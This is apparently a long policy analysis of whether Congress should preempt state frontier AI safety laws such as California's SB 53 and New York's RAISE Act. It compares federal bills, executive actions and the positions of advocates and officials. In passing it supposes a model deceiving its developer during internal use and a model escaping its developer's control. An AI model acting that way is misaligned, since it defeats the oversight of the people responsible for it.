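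Sponsors choose friendly quotes for their press releases, so these quotes don't show what most safety groups thought. Fathom and AVERI also work on independent verification of AI systems, which the bill would make compulsory. Their support is more informative about the audit provisions than about whether those provisions justify preemption. Still, Bullock's prediction looks at least partly right, because several critics of the June draft welcomed a narrower one.

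ARI remained unconvinced. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson credited the sponsors with fixing some problems but objected that preemption would start immediately and never expire. He also thought courts might apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers, and he questioned letting developers judge for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justify releasing it.

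ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for enforceable federal rules, on the grounds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. ARI therefore agrees with the bill's supporters that there should be a federal law, but disagrees about what the public should give up for it and how much it should require of developers.

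### If the federal half fails

States would lose their powers as soon as the trade took effect, while the federal protections would depend on later officials and Congresses. This is the trade's weakest point, and the July bill only partly addresses it.

The July text could end state duties before their federal replacements begin. Suppose it became law on March 1, 2027. If it displaces SB 53, as the sponsors intend, California could no longer enforce its framework requirement from that day. The Commerce Department would have until August 28 to set minimum standards for federal frameworks and open a channel for incident reports. Developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish those frameworks and hire a compliance auditor. The duty to publish a report with each new model would apply immediately, but for up to a year a company could abandon its California framework without breaking either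 law. Licensed auditors would probably become available even later, since ARI expects that market to take years to develop. AVERI's proposal would close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins, and it would place very little extra burden on developers.

Weak enforcement would be harder to prevent. Bullock warned in June that Commerce might not prioritise the law, because Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The July bill gives most of the work to an Under Secretary whom the Secretary appoints. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical analysis of the bill, predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office" unless the sponsors revise the text.

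The bill would let state attorneys general sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. They would first have to opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, so a reluctant Under Secretary might delay the states by not writing the regulations. If the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued, and a lenient federal settlement could then end the matter.

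Bullock replies that an unenforced federal law is still useful, because a later administration could enforce it if a serious incident changed the politics. This is true, but under preemption California could not enforce its own law in the meantime. The argument is much stronger for a federal law that leaves state laws in place.

If Congress repealed the whole act, the preemption would end too, and states could ordinarily resume enforcing any laws they had kept on the books. The greater risk is that Congress repeals only the federal duties. Nothing in the bill's preemption section makes it depend on the rest of the act, so a later Congress could abolish the federal audits and keep the ban on state ones.

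The Under Secretary could produce a similar result without Congress. The bill lets this official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. A higher threshold would release some companies from the federal duties that replace state ones. The preemption would still protect those companies from state duties, because it covers anyone who builds or trains an AI model, whatever their size. However, the bill requires the thresholds to cover developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, so a court might overturn an extreme increase.

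Under the June draft, both preemption and CAISI's authorities would have ended after three years, according to Roll Call. If Congress had done nothing, states would have regained their powers at about the time the federal office lost its own. The July bill has no expiry date, which keeps the federal duties from lapsing through neglect, but states would need a new act of Congress to escape the law if it failed. To give states a way out while keeping the federal duties permanent, the sponsors could end the preemption of any state duty if Congress repeals its federal replacement or Commerce fails to put that replacement into effect.

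### The terms after the November election

Trahan's November 19 outline would solve much of this problem with floor preemption, because states could keep enforcing their stricter rules even if the federal government didn't enforce its own. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, an elected member of the House Democratic leadership, also rejects a federal ceiling and is drafting a bill with a floor.

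But states would give up very little under a federal floor, so companies would gain little from it. Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Trahan would still need some Republican votes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a presidential veto or to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. If Republicans insist on more than a floor, she could return to the narrow July clause with AVERI's delay and a way out for states. That would give companies a single set of rules for as long as the federal government applied them.

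## The case for keeping state frontier laws in force

Opponents of preemption think that even a narrow trade would replace existing laws with a federal law that might not work. California can already sue a large developer that breaks the promises in its safety framework, and New York will be able to from January 1. A federal standard would protect people only once Congress had passed it, an agency had written the rules and officials had chosen to enforce them. If the state laws stayed in force alongside it, the public would go unprotected only if both levels of government failed, though a few very large companies would have to duplicate some paperwork.

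On this view, Congress does not need to trade away state laws to get federal transparency rules. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 letter from a coalition of advocacy groups to congressional leaders, says that the draft's transparency duties are worth having and that Congress could pass them "on their own merits". The argument is sound, but a bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and some Republicans will want preemption in return.

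People who want to keep the state laws disagree about what they would concede. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO rejected the June draft's preemption outright. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), would accept a strong federal law that allowed stricter state ones, and Trahan's November outline is similar. The National Governors Association and Utah's Doug Fiefia would let the federal government regulate catastrophic risk but keep the states' power to regulate how people use AI.

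Public Citizen objected that states would lose their powers at once in return for safeguards that Congress would produce "eventually". Its technology counsel, J.B. Branch, cited Congress's failure to pass meaningful protections for children online or for consumer data in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. This is a good objection to overriding state laws on discrimination or AI companions, which the draft did not replace. It is less accurate about frontier models, because the draft imposed binding duties on their developers. Branch did not say whether any federal law could be strong enough to justify preemption.

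### States as a backstop

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also supports federal guardrails, but he said the July bill's preemption would leave "a serious hole in regulatory oversight", ARI reports. State laws can serve as a backstop when federal oversight fails. Suppose the federal office stopped checking whether developers followed their safety frameworks, and a developer quietly dropped a test it had promised to run. With SB 53 in force, California's attorney general could still sue. The threat would matter even if California rarely sued, because the developer could not count on a friendly administration in Washington to protect it.

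The sponsors of the June draft answered that federal and state attorneys general would enforce a single standard together, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Shared enforcement helps if federal prosecutors do nothing, but not if the standard is weak, because the states would be enforcing the same standard. Trahan's office also cited the Clean Air Act as a model, but that law lets states set stricter limits for factories and power plants than the federal government does.

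Current state laws have a similar weakness, because developers write their own frameworks. Illinois's yearly audit, which starts in 2028, should help the state see whether a company keeps its promises, but it won't make those promises more ambitious. The backstop is therefore more useful when federal officials stop enforcing the law than when Congress asks too little of developers.

Illinois's audit requirement also supports an older argument for state power. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and Keith says their experiments give Congress examples to build on. No other state requires an audit of frontier developers. If Illinois keeps its law, Congress can learn whether the audits find anything before deciding what to require nationally.

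### The letters from state lawmakers and attorneys general

On June 16, 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption in the June draft. The Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) credits Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, with leading the effort. The signers included Fiefia and the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes.

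The legislators hardly discuss frontier safety in their letter, which ARI (2026) published. They mention "new cyber risks" once, but otherwise write about chatbots that encourage self-harm, artists whose work AI companies take, discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and the strain data centers put on the electricity grid. They feared that the draft would override all state laws on developing AI models without putting a federal framework in their place. They also predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court against laws that Congress meant to spare.

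Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) describes the signers as opposing any preemption of state AI laws. Their letter makes a narrower objection, to the draft's three-year preemption, and offers to collaborate on "thoughtful national policy". They also wrote it five weeks before the July bill, which left most of the laws they were defending in place. The letter is strong evidence of bipartisan opposition to broad preemption, but it doesn't show how many signers would fight to keep SB 53 if Congress left all other state AI laws in force. Public Knowledge, for example, came to support the July bill because the narrower clause addressed its central concern, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

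In November 2025, while Republicans were trying to attach preemption to the defense bill, attorneys general from 36 states and other jurisdictions wrote to Congress opposing a ban on state AI laws. They stressed scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with children and older people (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They said that blocking state laws before Congress had set national standards "risks disastrous consequences for our communities" (Carrier Management, 2025). Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53 as California's attorney general, signed the letter (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025). Attorneys general from both parties had also opposed the ten-year moratorium that summer.

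Both times, the attorneys general were opposing a ban with no federal rules to replace state laws, and they said they would work with Congress on "a substantive effort". Some Republican state lawmakers take the same position. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told NPR that she dislikes a patchwork and would welcome strong federal legislation, "but until that exists" states must be able to pass laws.

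Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, made a different argument to NPR, that states are the first to see a problem and can act on it quickly. This is plausible when a chatbot harms a child, because the parents may well call their state representative. It is less plausible when a model deceives its developer during internal use, because a state would probably learn of it only if a law like SB 53 required the developer to report it.

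### Leaving catastrophic risk to Washington

On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced principles from a council led by two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. Under these principles, as *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises them, the federal government would handle national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, and states would protect their residents and govern how people and organisations use it. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models, mandatory reports of serious incidents, and federal and state rules that don't duplicate or contradict each other.

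SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 mostly regulate how companies develop and test models, so this division would assign their subject matter to the federal government. Here the governors are closer to Bullock's trade than to Public Citizen's position. But they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws, and they will judge any preemption proposal against their association's standing Principles of Federalism, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* reports that when Moore formed the council in early October, he said that without federal leadership "the governors cannot just sit on our hands".

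Fiefia would divide authority in nearly the same way. At the December 1 panel he said the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he also plans to bring back his own frontier bill in Utah. He told NPR in March that members of Congress "not only will not act, they can't act", so he would apparently leave catastrophic risk to the federal government only once it was ready to address it.

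Congress may take a long time to pass a comprehensive AI law. Keith reports that neither Fiefia nor Butler expected one within a year, and that Schruers questioned how comprehensive any law would be. Obernolte was more hopeful, saying on the day the governors published their principles that Congress could still pass a bill before the end of 2026, according to Townhall.

The timing of preemption matters more than the line between development and use. Most supporters of the trade and most people who share the governors' view could probably accept AVERI's proposal to keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins. They would still have to decide where development ends and use begins, which *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) treats as part of a problem that Congress can't resolve "in a single stroke".

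### Which law is "more protective"

A federal floor would leave states' stronger rules in force, so states would not have to give up regulating frontier AI safety. Butler proposes that Congress identify the strongest protections states have adopted and match them. This approach is difficult to apply when a state law is stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

New York's law would raise this problem if Congress enacted the duties in the June draft as a floor, because it is stricter than the draft on reporting deadlines but looser on audits. The draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required licensed auditors to check large developers twice a year. New York allows 72 hours for the report and requires no audit.

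One way to settle the matter is to compare the laws duty by duty. New York's deadline survives because it is stricter than the federal one, and the federal audit rule applies because New York has none. A developer must then meet both deadlines and accept two audits a year. It faces the tougher rule on each subject, a combination that neither legislature chose.

The alternative is to compare the laws as wholes. A judge or official would have to weigh New York's report, which arrives twelve days sooner, against the two audits a year that federal law requires, with no common measure for comparing them. If the audits counted for more, New York's whole law would be preempted, including its 72-hour deadline, even though nothing in the federal law is as fast. New York could keep the deadline by moving it into a separate statute or by adding an audit that federal law already required. Neither change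 would make anyone safer, which is a good reason to compare the laws duty by duty instead.

Fiefia's bill shows that this comparison can also work against a state. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that the bill gave developers 15 days to report incidents and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. If the July bill's duties became a floor, the federal 72-hour deadline would replace Utah's. The right to sue would remain because the July bill has no equivalent.

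Even on a single duty, a state rule can be stricter than the federal rule in one way and looser in another. New York requires developers to report stolen model weights within 72 hours, but only if someone is hurt. A federal rule that covered every theft but allowed 15 days would be broader and slower. Congress could handle this by applying the stricter rule to each event, so developers would have 72 hours to report a theft that causes injury and 15 days to report any other. In other cases, neither rule is clearly stricter. If a state required developers to publish audit findings that federal law kept confidential, the public would learn more, but attackers might also learn of weaknesses to exploit.

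After Trahan published her outline, Broadband Breakfast asked who would make these judgments. Existing federal laws handle this in different ways. Under the health privacy rules that implement HIPAA, a 1996 law, state and federal law are compared provision by provision, and a state provision can survive if it gives patients more privacy or better access to their records. Under the Clean Air Act, California determines whether its own car emissions standards are at least as protective "in the aggregate" as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency then decides, on limited grounds, whether to grant the state a waiver. The agency withdrew part of a 2013 waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022, under a new president.

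If the Commerce Department had that power over AI laws, a state's backstop would depend on the officials it was meant to guard against. Courts would be more independent but slower, and a developer might refuse to comply with a state law while arguing that the law was not more protective. The state legislators' worry about lawsuits applies here too. A better clause would presume that a state duty survives and make the developer prove otherwise.

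### Whether a floor leaves the patchwork in place

Industry objects to a floor mainly because any state could still add to the federal rules at its next session, leaving companies without a single rulebook. Schruers warned the December panel that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave certain states.

The point about smaller businesses has little force against the frontier laws, which put their heaviest duties on large developers. The general objection is stronger. If ten states each required a yearly audit against different criteria, a large developer might have to pay for ten examinations of the same framework. The laws would not contradict one another, since the developer could obey all ten, but the additional audits would add very little safety.

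Butler replies that a strong enough federal law would provide the common standard, and ordinary conflict preemption would resolve direct conflicts. Under that doctrine, federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. If federal law ordered a developer to keep a security flaw secret and a state law ordered it to publish the flaw, the federal law would prevail, regardless of which was more protective.

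This answers the worry about contradictions but not the one about ten audits. A floor that matched the strongest state rules would give legislatures less reason to add their own, but Schruers is right that it can't guarantee uniformity. How much that matters depends on how many states add duties. Supporters of preemption often count bills rather than laws. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites an Institute for Family Studies survey that found 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 through 2025. Only 33 of them regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Only three states have frontier safety laws.

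Ordinary conflict preemption could also remove more state law than Butler wants. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit claiming that a carmaker should have installed an airbag. Federal rules had let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would frustrate that choice. A developer could similarly argue that Congress chose a 15-day deadline to allow time for careful investigation, and that New York's 72-hour deadline would defeat that purpose. To prevent this, Congress would have to write that its duties are minimums and that a state duty is not an obstacle to federal law merely because it is stricter. Congress could separately limit repeated audits by making states accept a federal audit for whatever it covers and letting them require checks only on the rest.

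## Which state laws would fall under preemption without a federal replacement

Some federal measures would stop states from enforcing AI laws and would impose no federal safety duties on developers. The broadest was the ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025, which would almost certainly have kept California and New York from enforcing SB 53 and the RAISE Act. After it failed, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order. By the end of November 2026, the order had apparently led to no lawsuit or funding cut over either statute.

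### The 2025 moratorium

The House passed the moratorium on May 22, 2025, as part of the budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce", according to the text quoted by the law firm DLA Piper.

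California could have argued that SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework neither limits nor restricts a model, because the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. But if a developer's framework promised not to release a model that could help build a bioweapon until certain protections were added, releasing the model without them would violate SB 53. The state would then be enforcing a restriction on the model, even though the developer wrote that restriction.

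"Otherwise regulating" is broader still. A court would probably have rejected an argument by California that SB 53 regulates companies and not models, since every AI law places its duties on people or companies, and on that reading the moratorium would have covered nothing. California could have made a better argument that "otherwise regulating" should cover only rules similar to limits and restrictions. That might have preserved the duty to publish simple facts about a model, such as its release date and supported languages, but it would have done much less to protect the framework requirement.

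The wording about interstate commerce might also have left in force the duty to send California summaries of risks from internal use, because a model that no customer has used has arguably not entered interstate commerce. But courts usually read the phrase broadly, so the state could not have relied on that argument.

None of the exceptions would have exempted SB 53's framework duty from preemption. One protected laws meant to "remove legal impediments to, or facilitate the deployment or operation of" AI, according to the text preserved in News Sniffer's *Republicans propose prohibiting US states from regulating AI for 10 years*. The framework duty only adds a legal obligation. Another exception, which the House added before the vote, covered state laws with criminal penalties, but SB 53's penalties are civil. An exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology would not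 have covered the duty either, because SB 53 applies only to frontier AI.

The part of SB 53 that creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research, would have been safe from preemption because it does not regulate anyone's model.

The House text banned enforcement, so California could still have enacted SB 53 in September 2025. But if the moratorium had become law with the rest of the budget bill that July, the state's attorney general could not have sued a developer for breaking its own framework until July 2035. New York could not have enforced its framework duty either. It might have kept its requirement that large developers file ownership details, on the grounds that this regulates a company's paperwork and not its AI, but it would have had almost no power to regulate frontier models.

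In June the Senate drafted a version that tied the ban to federal broadband money (Tech Policy Press, 2025). Negotiators later shortened the ban from ten years to five (Future of Privacy Forum). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then forced the 99–1 vote that removed the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The tally overstates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had promoted the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail.

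The later attempt through the defense bill failed too, so SB 53 took effect on schedule.

### Whether the executive order was aimed at frontier laws

Trump named only one state law, Colorado's AI Act, in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. SB 53 was already law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

The order could still reach SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require disclosure and reporting. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information". The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* lists both acts among the laws that the order might affect.

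Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption proposal for Congress, and that proposal became the White House framework of March 2026. The state laws he told them to spare did not include laws on catastrophic risk, though he let them exempt other subjects as well.

### The Justice Department task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in a January 9, 2026 memo. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the task force would challenge state laws as unconstitutional burdens on interstate commerce, overridden by existing federal regulations, or otherwise illegal.

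The task force's win in Colorado did not concern a frontier law. The department had apparently not sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by late November. Jung mentions no such suit in his June review of the task force's work, and neither does Broadband Breakfast in its November 29 account of the preemption fight.

Such a suit would be hard to win on the commerce argument. A state law fails on that ground if it favors local businesses or burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the state's residents. SB 53 treats Texas and California developers alike, and most of the burden is writing documents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The argument from existing federal regulations looks even weaker, because no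 federal regulation requires frontier developers to publish safety plans or report critical safety incidents.

SB 53 is more vulnerable under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories of content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to take a public position on the disputed question of how dangerous its models are. California could answer that a framework mostly describes the company's safety procedures, which makes it more like an ordinary product disclosure. That answer seems stronger the more a framework sticks to procedures, but a court might treat a company's judgments about catastrophic risk differently.

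The task force may also have trouble finding a private plaintiff to work with. Jung notes that the department relied on one in Colorado and would have a harder time in cases it brings alone. Many kinds of company could have challenged Colorado's law, but SB 53's duties fall only on frontier developers. xAI has published a framework under SB 53, though Bullock finds it thin. Jung reports that Anthropic has argued that any federal preemption should be "construed narrowly", so it seems unlikely to sue.

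### The Commerce Department's list

The Commerce Department was supposed to publish its evaluation of state laws by March 11, 2026. In a February 19 letter, Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, asked it to include the RAISE Act and Colorado's law, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The department doesn't have to adopt their view.

The department had still not published the evaluation on June 22, as Jung reported, and Broadband Breakfast's November account does not mention one. So there is no known official finding that either frontier law is onerous. Even a published evaluation would only be the executive branch's opinion of a state law, so a developer that missed SB 53's deadline for an incident report could not cite it as a defense.

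The delay matters more for the part of the order that directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC must begin considering it within 90 days of the list's publication. This part of the order comes closest to the subject of SB 53. An FCC regulation could override SB 53's reporting rules without a new act of Congress, because federal regulations can preempt state law when an agency acts within its legal powers.

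It is doubtful that the FCC has that power. Congress created it to regulate communications such as radio, television and telephone service, and offering a model over the internet does not make its developer a telephone company. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, have opposed FCC efforts to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the FCC adopted a standard anyway, a court would probably have to rule on its validity before anyone knew how much of SB 53 remained in force.

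### The broadband money

Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold "non-deployment" broadband funds from states with laws on the list. These funds come from the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021, and pay for things other than building networks, such as job training and telehealth connections.

These funds can be large. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that New Hampshire, which has no frontier law, received $18.6 million to build networks and has nearly $200 million left for other purposes. Nationally, about $21 billion remained after states planned their construction projects, though the department has said some of it may go to further construction.

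Keith reports that, as of September 30, the department had issued no guidance on non-deployment funds for any state. A bipartisan group of senators was urging it to release the terms. The delay was therefore not a penalty for California's and New York's AI laws, since every other state was waiting for this money too.

California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD construction money in November under conditions that it disputes. The dispute concerns the state's net neutrality law and other telecom rules, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). It is not an example of California losing money over SB 53.

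If the department withheld funds over a frontier law, the state could challenge the condition in court. Congress set up the program to expand internet access, and an agency generally can't impose a condition that Congress did not authorise. Trump acknowledged that limit by ordering the department to withhold the money only to the extent federal law allows.

### The FTC's proposed policy statement

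The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on a policy statement that Trump had ordered it to write. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), people expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers the answers toward some other goal, even when it is trying to comply with a state law. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) cited Colorado's law as its example and did not name SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

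The theory fits the frontier laws poorly. The closest case would be a developer whose framework calls for training its model to refuse accurate instructions for making a pathogen, which a lawyer could call suppressing a truthful answer. But few customers reasonably expect help with a bioweapon, and neither state requires that particular safeguard. The FTC also says a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. SB 53 encourages such disclosure by requiring companies to publish their approach to safeguards and any general restrictions on model use.

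The statement would have limited legal force even against a law it fits. It is guidance rather than a rule, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out. If the FTC sued a company over its AI's answers, a judge would have to decide whether federal law overrides the state law the company was following. EPIC (2026) told the FTC in its comments that the suggested conflict is false. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal.

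### Why the laws remain in force, and where the pressure comes from

A president can direct federal agencies, but he can't repeal a California statute or order the state's attorney general to stop enforcing it. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress preempts them. The possible FCC rule is only a partial exception, since it would depend on powers Congress had already granted. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), but an executive order criticising state laws does not preempt it.

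Federal officials can exempt a developer from parts of SB 53 through a contract, without going to court or Congress. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government. If the Defense Department bought a model on the condition that its developer publish nothing about it, the developer might not have to publish SB 53's transparency report. The exception is narrow because it excuses the developer only from the duties that the contract contradicts. SB 53 also already lets developers redact information for national security, so many contracts would not strictly conflict with it.

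A state could also agree to stop enforcing its own law. Trump told agencies to consider offering some grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. If such an agreement bound California's attorney general, developers would have the same duties under the law but little reason to fear penalties for violating them.

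Colorado shows that pressure can work before a judge rules on a law's validity. The state agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department joined xAI's suit, and its legislature later replaced the law. Frontier laws have fared better. After Trump signed the order, New York finished amending the RAISE Act and Illinois enacted SB 315. The White House may have had more influence in Utah, where it called a frontier bill, HB 286, "unfixable" and the bill failed.

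## Which state laws would fall under the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Congress could displace the frontier laws directly, and how much of them survived would depend on the wording of the preemption clause. Obernolte and Trahan have written two versions of that clause. The Great American AI Act, their June 2026 discussion draft, would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July as H.R. 9925, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas. In November, Trahan outlined a third version that would leave stricter state laws in force.

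Either of the first two versions would probably stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing most of their frontier laws. The June clause would also override several other state AI laws. The July clause is much narrower. It may not cover every duty in SB 53, and it's unclear whether "new" obligations include those already in force.

### The June draft's ban on regulating development

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban on enforcement alone would stop California's attorney general from suing under SB 53. "Continue in effect" makes clear that the ban covers existing laws. The word "establish" goes further than the 2025 moratorium, which would have let states pass AI laws that they couldn't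 yet enforce. Under the June draft, a legislature apparently couldn't use the ban period to pass a law that would take effect after the ban expired.

The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment. According to Bullock, who quotes the definition in full, this includes training the model and deciding whether it "satisfies applicable safety or capability thresholds for deployment". That decision is very close to the central duty in the state laws, which require large developers to set risk thresholds and review their models against them before release. California could argue that SB 53 only regulates what a company publishes about its development work. But SB 53 also requires companies to follow a framework, so California would be enforcing the kind of decision the definition describes. This weakens the state's argument, as it would have under the 2025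 moratorium.

Supporters and opponents of the draft agree that it covers the frontier laws. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft would "federalize" all three. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) describes them as development-level laws "by necessity", because only developers have the information the laws require.

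The draft exempts state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, so it is less certain whether some duties would be preempted. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and someone is injured. If this happens during testing before release, the state's incident-reporting rule concerns development and would be preempted. If it happens a month after release, the state could argue that the exception protects its rule. The developer might then have to report the accident after release to both the state and federal governments, but the one during testing only to the federal government.

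Internal use raises a similar problem. The preemption section defines deploying a model as making it available for use, and doesn't require the user to be outside the company. If a developer gave an unreleased model to its own engineers, California could argue that the model was already deployed and that the state could still demand summaries of the risks from internal use.

The draft also preserves laws of general applicability and common-law remedies, such as product liability claims. The Institute for Law & AI notes that experts disagree about what "generally applicable" means in AI preemption, but it expects a court would not apply the label to SB 53, which specifically regulates AI companies. Another exception lets states use the powers the draft gives them, so state attorneys general could enforce the federal duties.

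The ban would expire after three years, along with the federal transparency and audit duties (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

### How courts might read "specifically regulating"

Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to decide which state laws it covers. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with a connection to AI. He considers it broader than "expressly regulates" in the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email. Under the CAN-SPAM wording, a court looks at whether the text of the state law names the subject of the federal law.

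Bullock thinks courts would consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. Under this test, a law would be preempted if it mainly regulated development in practice, or if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had ordered slaughterhouses to kill pigs that could not walk and had banned the sale of their meat. Federal law allowed a slaughterhouse to hold such a pig for inspection and process it if it passed, and barred states from adding their own rules on slaughterhouse operations. California argued that its sales ban was a rule about sales. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, a state could control how slaughterhouses worked simply by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked. (Bullock describes the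 pigs as inhumanely raised, but the case concerned animals too sick or injured to walk.)

By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption under the June draft by banning the sale of any model whose developer had skipped a particular safety test. The ban would be worded as a rule about sales, but developers would have to change their testing to comply.

The comparison is limited because, as Bullock acknowledges, the meat law's preemption clause was broader. The June draft also expressly protects state laws on distributing and offering AI products, while the meat law had no such broad exception for sales rules. A court would have to give the exception some effect without letting it defeat the ban. It could let states regulate what a product does when customers use it, but not how its developer trained or tested the underlying model.

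Analysts disagree about which side of that line state chatbot laws fall on. DLA Piper expects them to survive preemption. Bullock is unsure about laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which regulate the companies that operate chatbots but might in practice require changes to a model's training. ARI argues that a rule against chatbots encouraging suicide would be preempted because a company can comply only by training the model differently. But a company could also comply by filtering a finished model's answers, or by ending a dangerous conversation and showing a crisis line number. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks a law on how companies offer chatbots would be easier to save from preemption than one that requires changes to a model's training or design.

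ARI has a stronger point about evidence. When an algorithm discriminates, the proof may exist only in the developer's training records. General civil rights laws would still apply, so a victim could sue and ask the court to order the developer to hand over those records. But states might no longer be able to require developers to prepare or publish such records before a lawsuit.

### Other laws that the June draft would override

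News reports differed on which other California laws would be preempted. The Washington Examiner named AB 2013, the law on training-data summaries, while Roll Call also named part of SB 942, the labelling law. The FAQ from Trahan's office lists both.

AB 2013 applies to developers of every size. The draft would replace it with transparency duties for frontier developers only, so a startup with a small model would no longer have to publish anything about its training data. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would replace this requirement with voluntary standards. Trahan's office did not specify which part of SB 942 would be preempted. But people generate this content after a model's release, so the office seems to have thought "development" covers at least some rules about finished products,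 which supports Bullock's functional reading.

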